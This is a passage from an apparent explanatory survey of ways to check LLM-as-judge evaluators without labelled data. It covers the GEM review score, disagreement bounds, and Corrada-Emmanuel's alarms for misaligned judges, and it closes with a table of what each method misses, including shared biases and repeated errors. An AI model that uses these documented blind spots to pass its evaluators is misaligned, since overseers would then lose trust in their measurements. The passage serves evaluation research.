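If reading one review makes the other eight times as probable, the score for that pair is log 8, or about 2.1. Before scoring, a separate model rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing doesn't raise the score. One version also subtracts whatever the paper's abstract alone would predict.

The other review does not have to be correct. In theory, a more informative reviewer scores at least about as well as one whose reviews are a noisier version of the same information. This result assumes that the two reviewers write independently of each other, given the paper, and that the language model estimates the probabilities well.

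GEM's scores correlated with human ratings of review quality about as well as GPT-4o's direct grades did. GEM's scores were also harder to manipulate, since adding the same meaningless sentences to every review significantly raised GPT-4o's grades but not GEM's scores.

However, a review can score well by repeating a mistake that other reviewers share, and it may get little credit for finding a flaw that everyone else missed. GEM also measures information, so a team cannot use it to find out how often an evaluator is right. The benchmark based on GEM uses published peer reviews for comparison, so it still needs human judgements, though they don't have to be correct.

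### Contradictions between judges

Some conclusions require no assumptions about how judges make errors. The disagreement identity implies that two judges' error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate. In the earlier example, the two models disagreed on 22% of the code, so at least one of them must be wrong on 11% or more of it. If a team requires both judges to be at least 95% accurate, disagreement on more than 10% of cases means that at least one falls short.

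*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with several options. For every possible count of how often each option is the correct answer, the method checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they could not under any of these counts, at least one judge must be below the requirement.

In the main example, two graders compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers and choose A, B or a tie for each pair. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the majority vote of a benchmark's authors. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one grader must be less than 50% accurate on one of the three options. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) lowers the figure to 46% for the same example.

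The published counts do not support either conclusion. Suppose the grader who chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times was always right. The other grader would then be right on three of the four As, 10 of the 18 Bs and all three ties, so both would be above 50% on every option. Each grader did fall below 50% on one option when other experts' votes were used as the correct answers, but the counts alone are not enough to show this.

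The general approach is still sound, as the simple rule about disagreement shows, but Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it has strict limits. An alarm doesn't identify which judge is at fault, and judges that agree on a wrong answer never set it off. These checks can therefore show that a group of judges is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

### What each method assumes and misses

The table includes the trained discriminator for comparison.

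| Method | Labels needed | Key assumption | What goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained discriminator | Usually hundreds of hard cases | Its error rate and the share of its errors that the evaluator also makes carry over to new work | Flaws that the labels never cover |
| Agreement among judges (Dawid–Skene) | None | Judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, and do better than chance | A bias common to all the judges |
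| Weighted panels (judge-aware ranking and AGORA) | None | Judges err independently once quality is fixed | A common bias, and the judges' absolute accuracy |
| Repeated verdicts from one judge | None | The judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones | Some mistakes that the judge repeats consistently |
| Risk scores for single decisions (SCUR) | None | Wrong decisions tend to be uncertain, unusual or unstable | Stable errors that the panel shares, and the overall error rate |
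| No-Data Algorithm | None in theory | The label follows from the rubric, and the evaluator fails challenges exactly when it mislabels | Wrong labels supported by near-copies, and flaws outside the rubric |
| Shared information (GEM) | None, but it needs other reviews | Reviewers write independently once the work is fixed | Mistakes that reviewers share |
| Consistency checks | None | Each case has a correct answer | Agreement on a wrong answer, and which judge is at fault |
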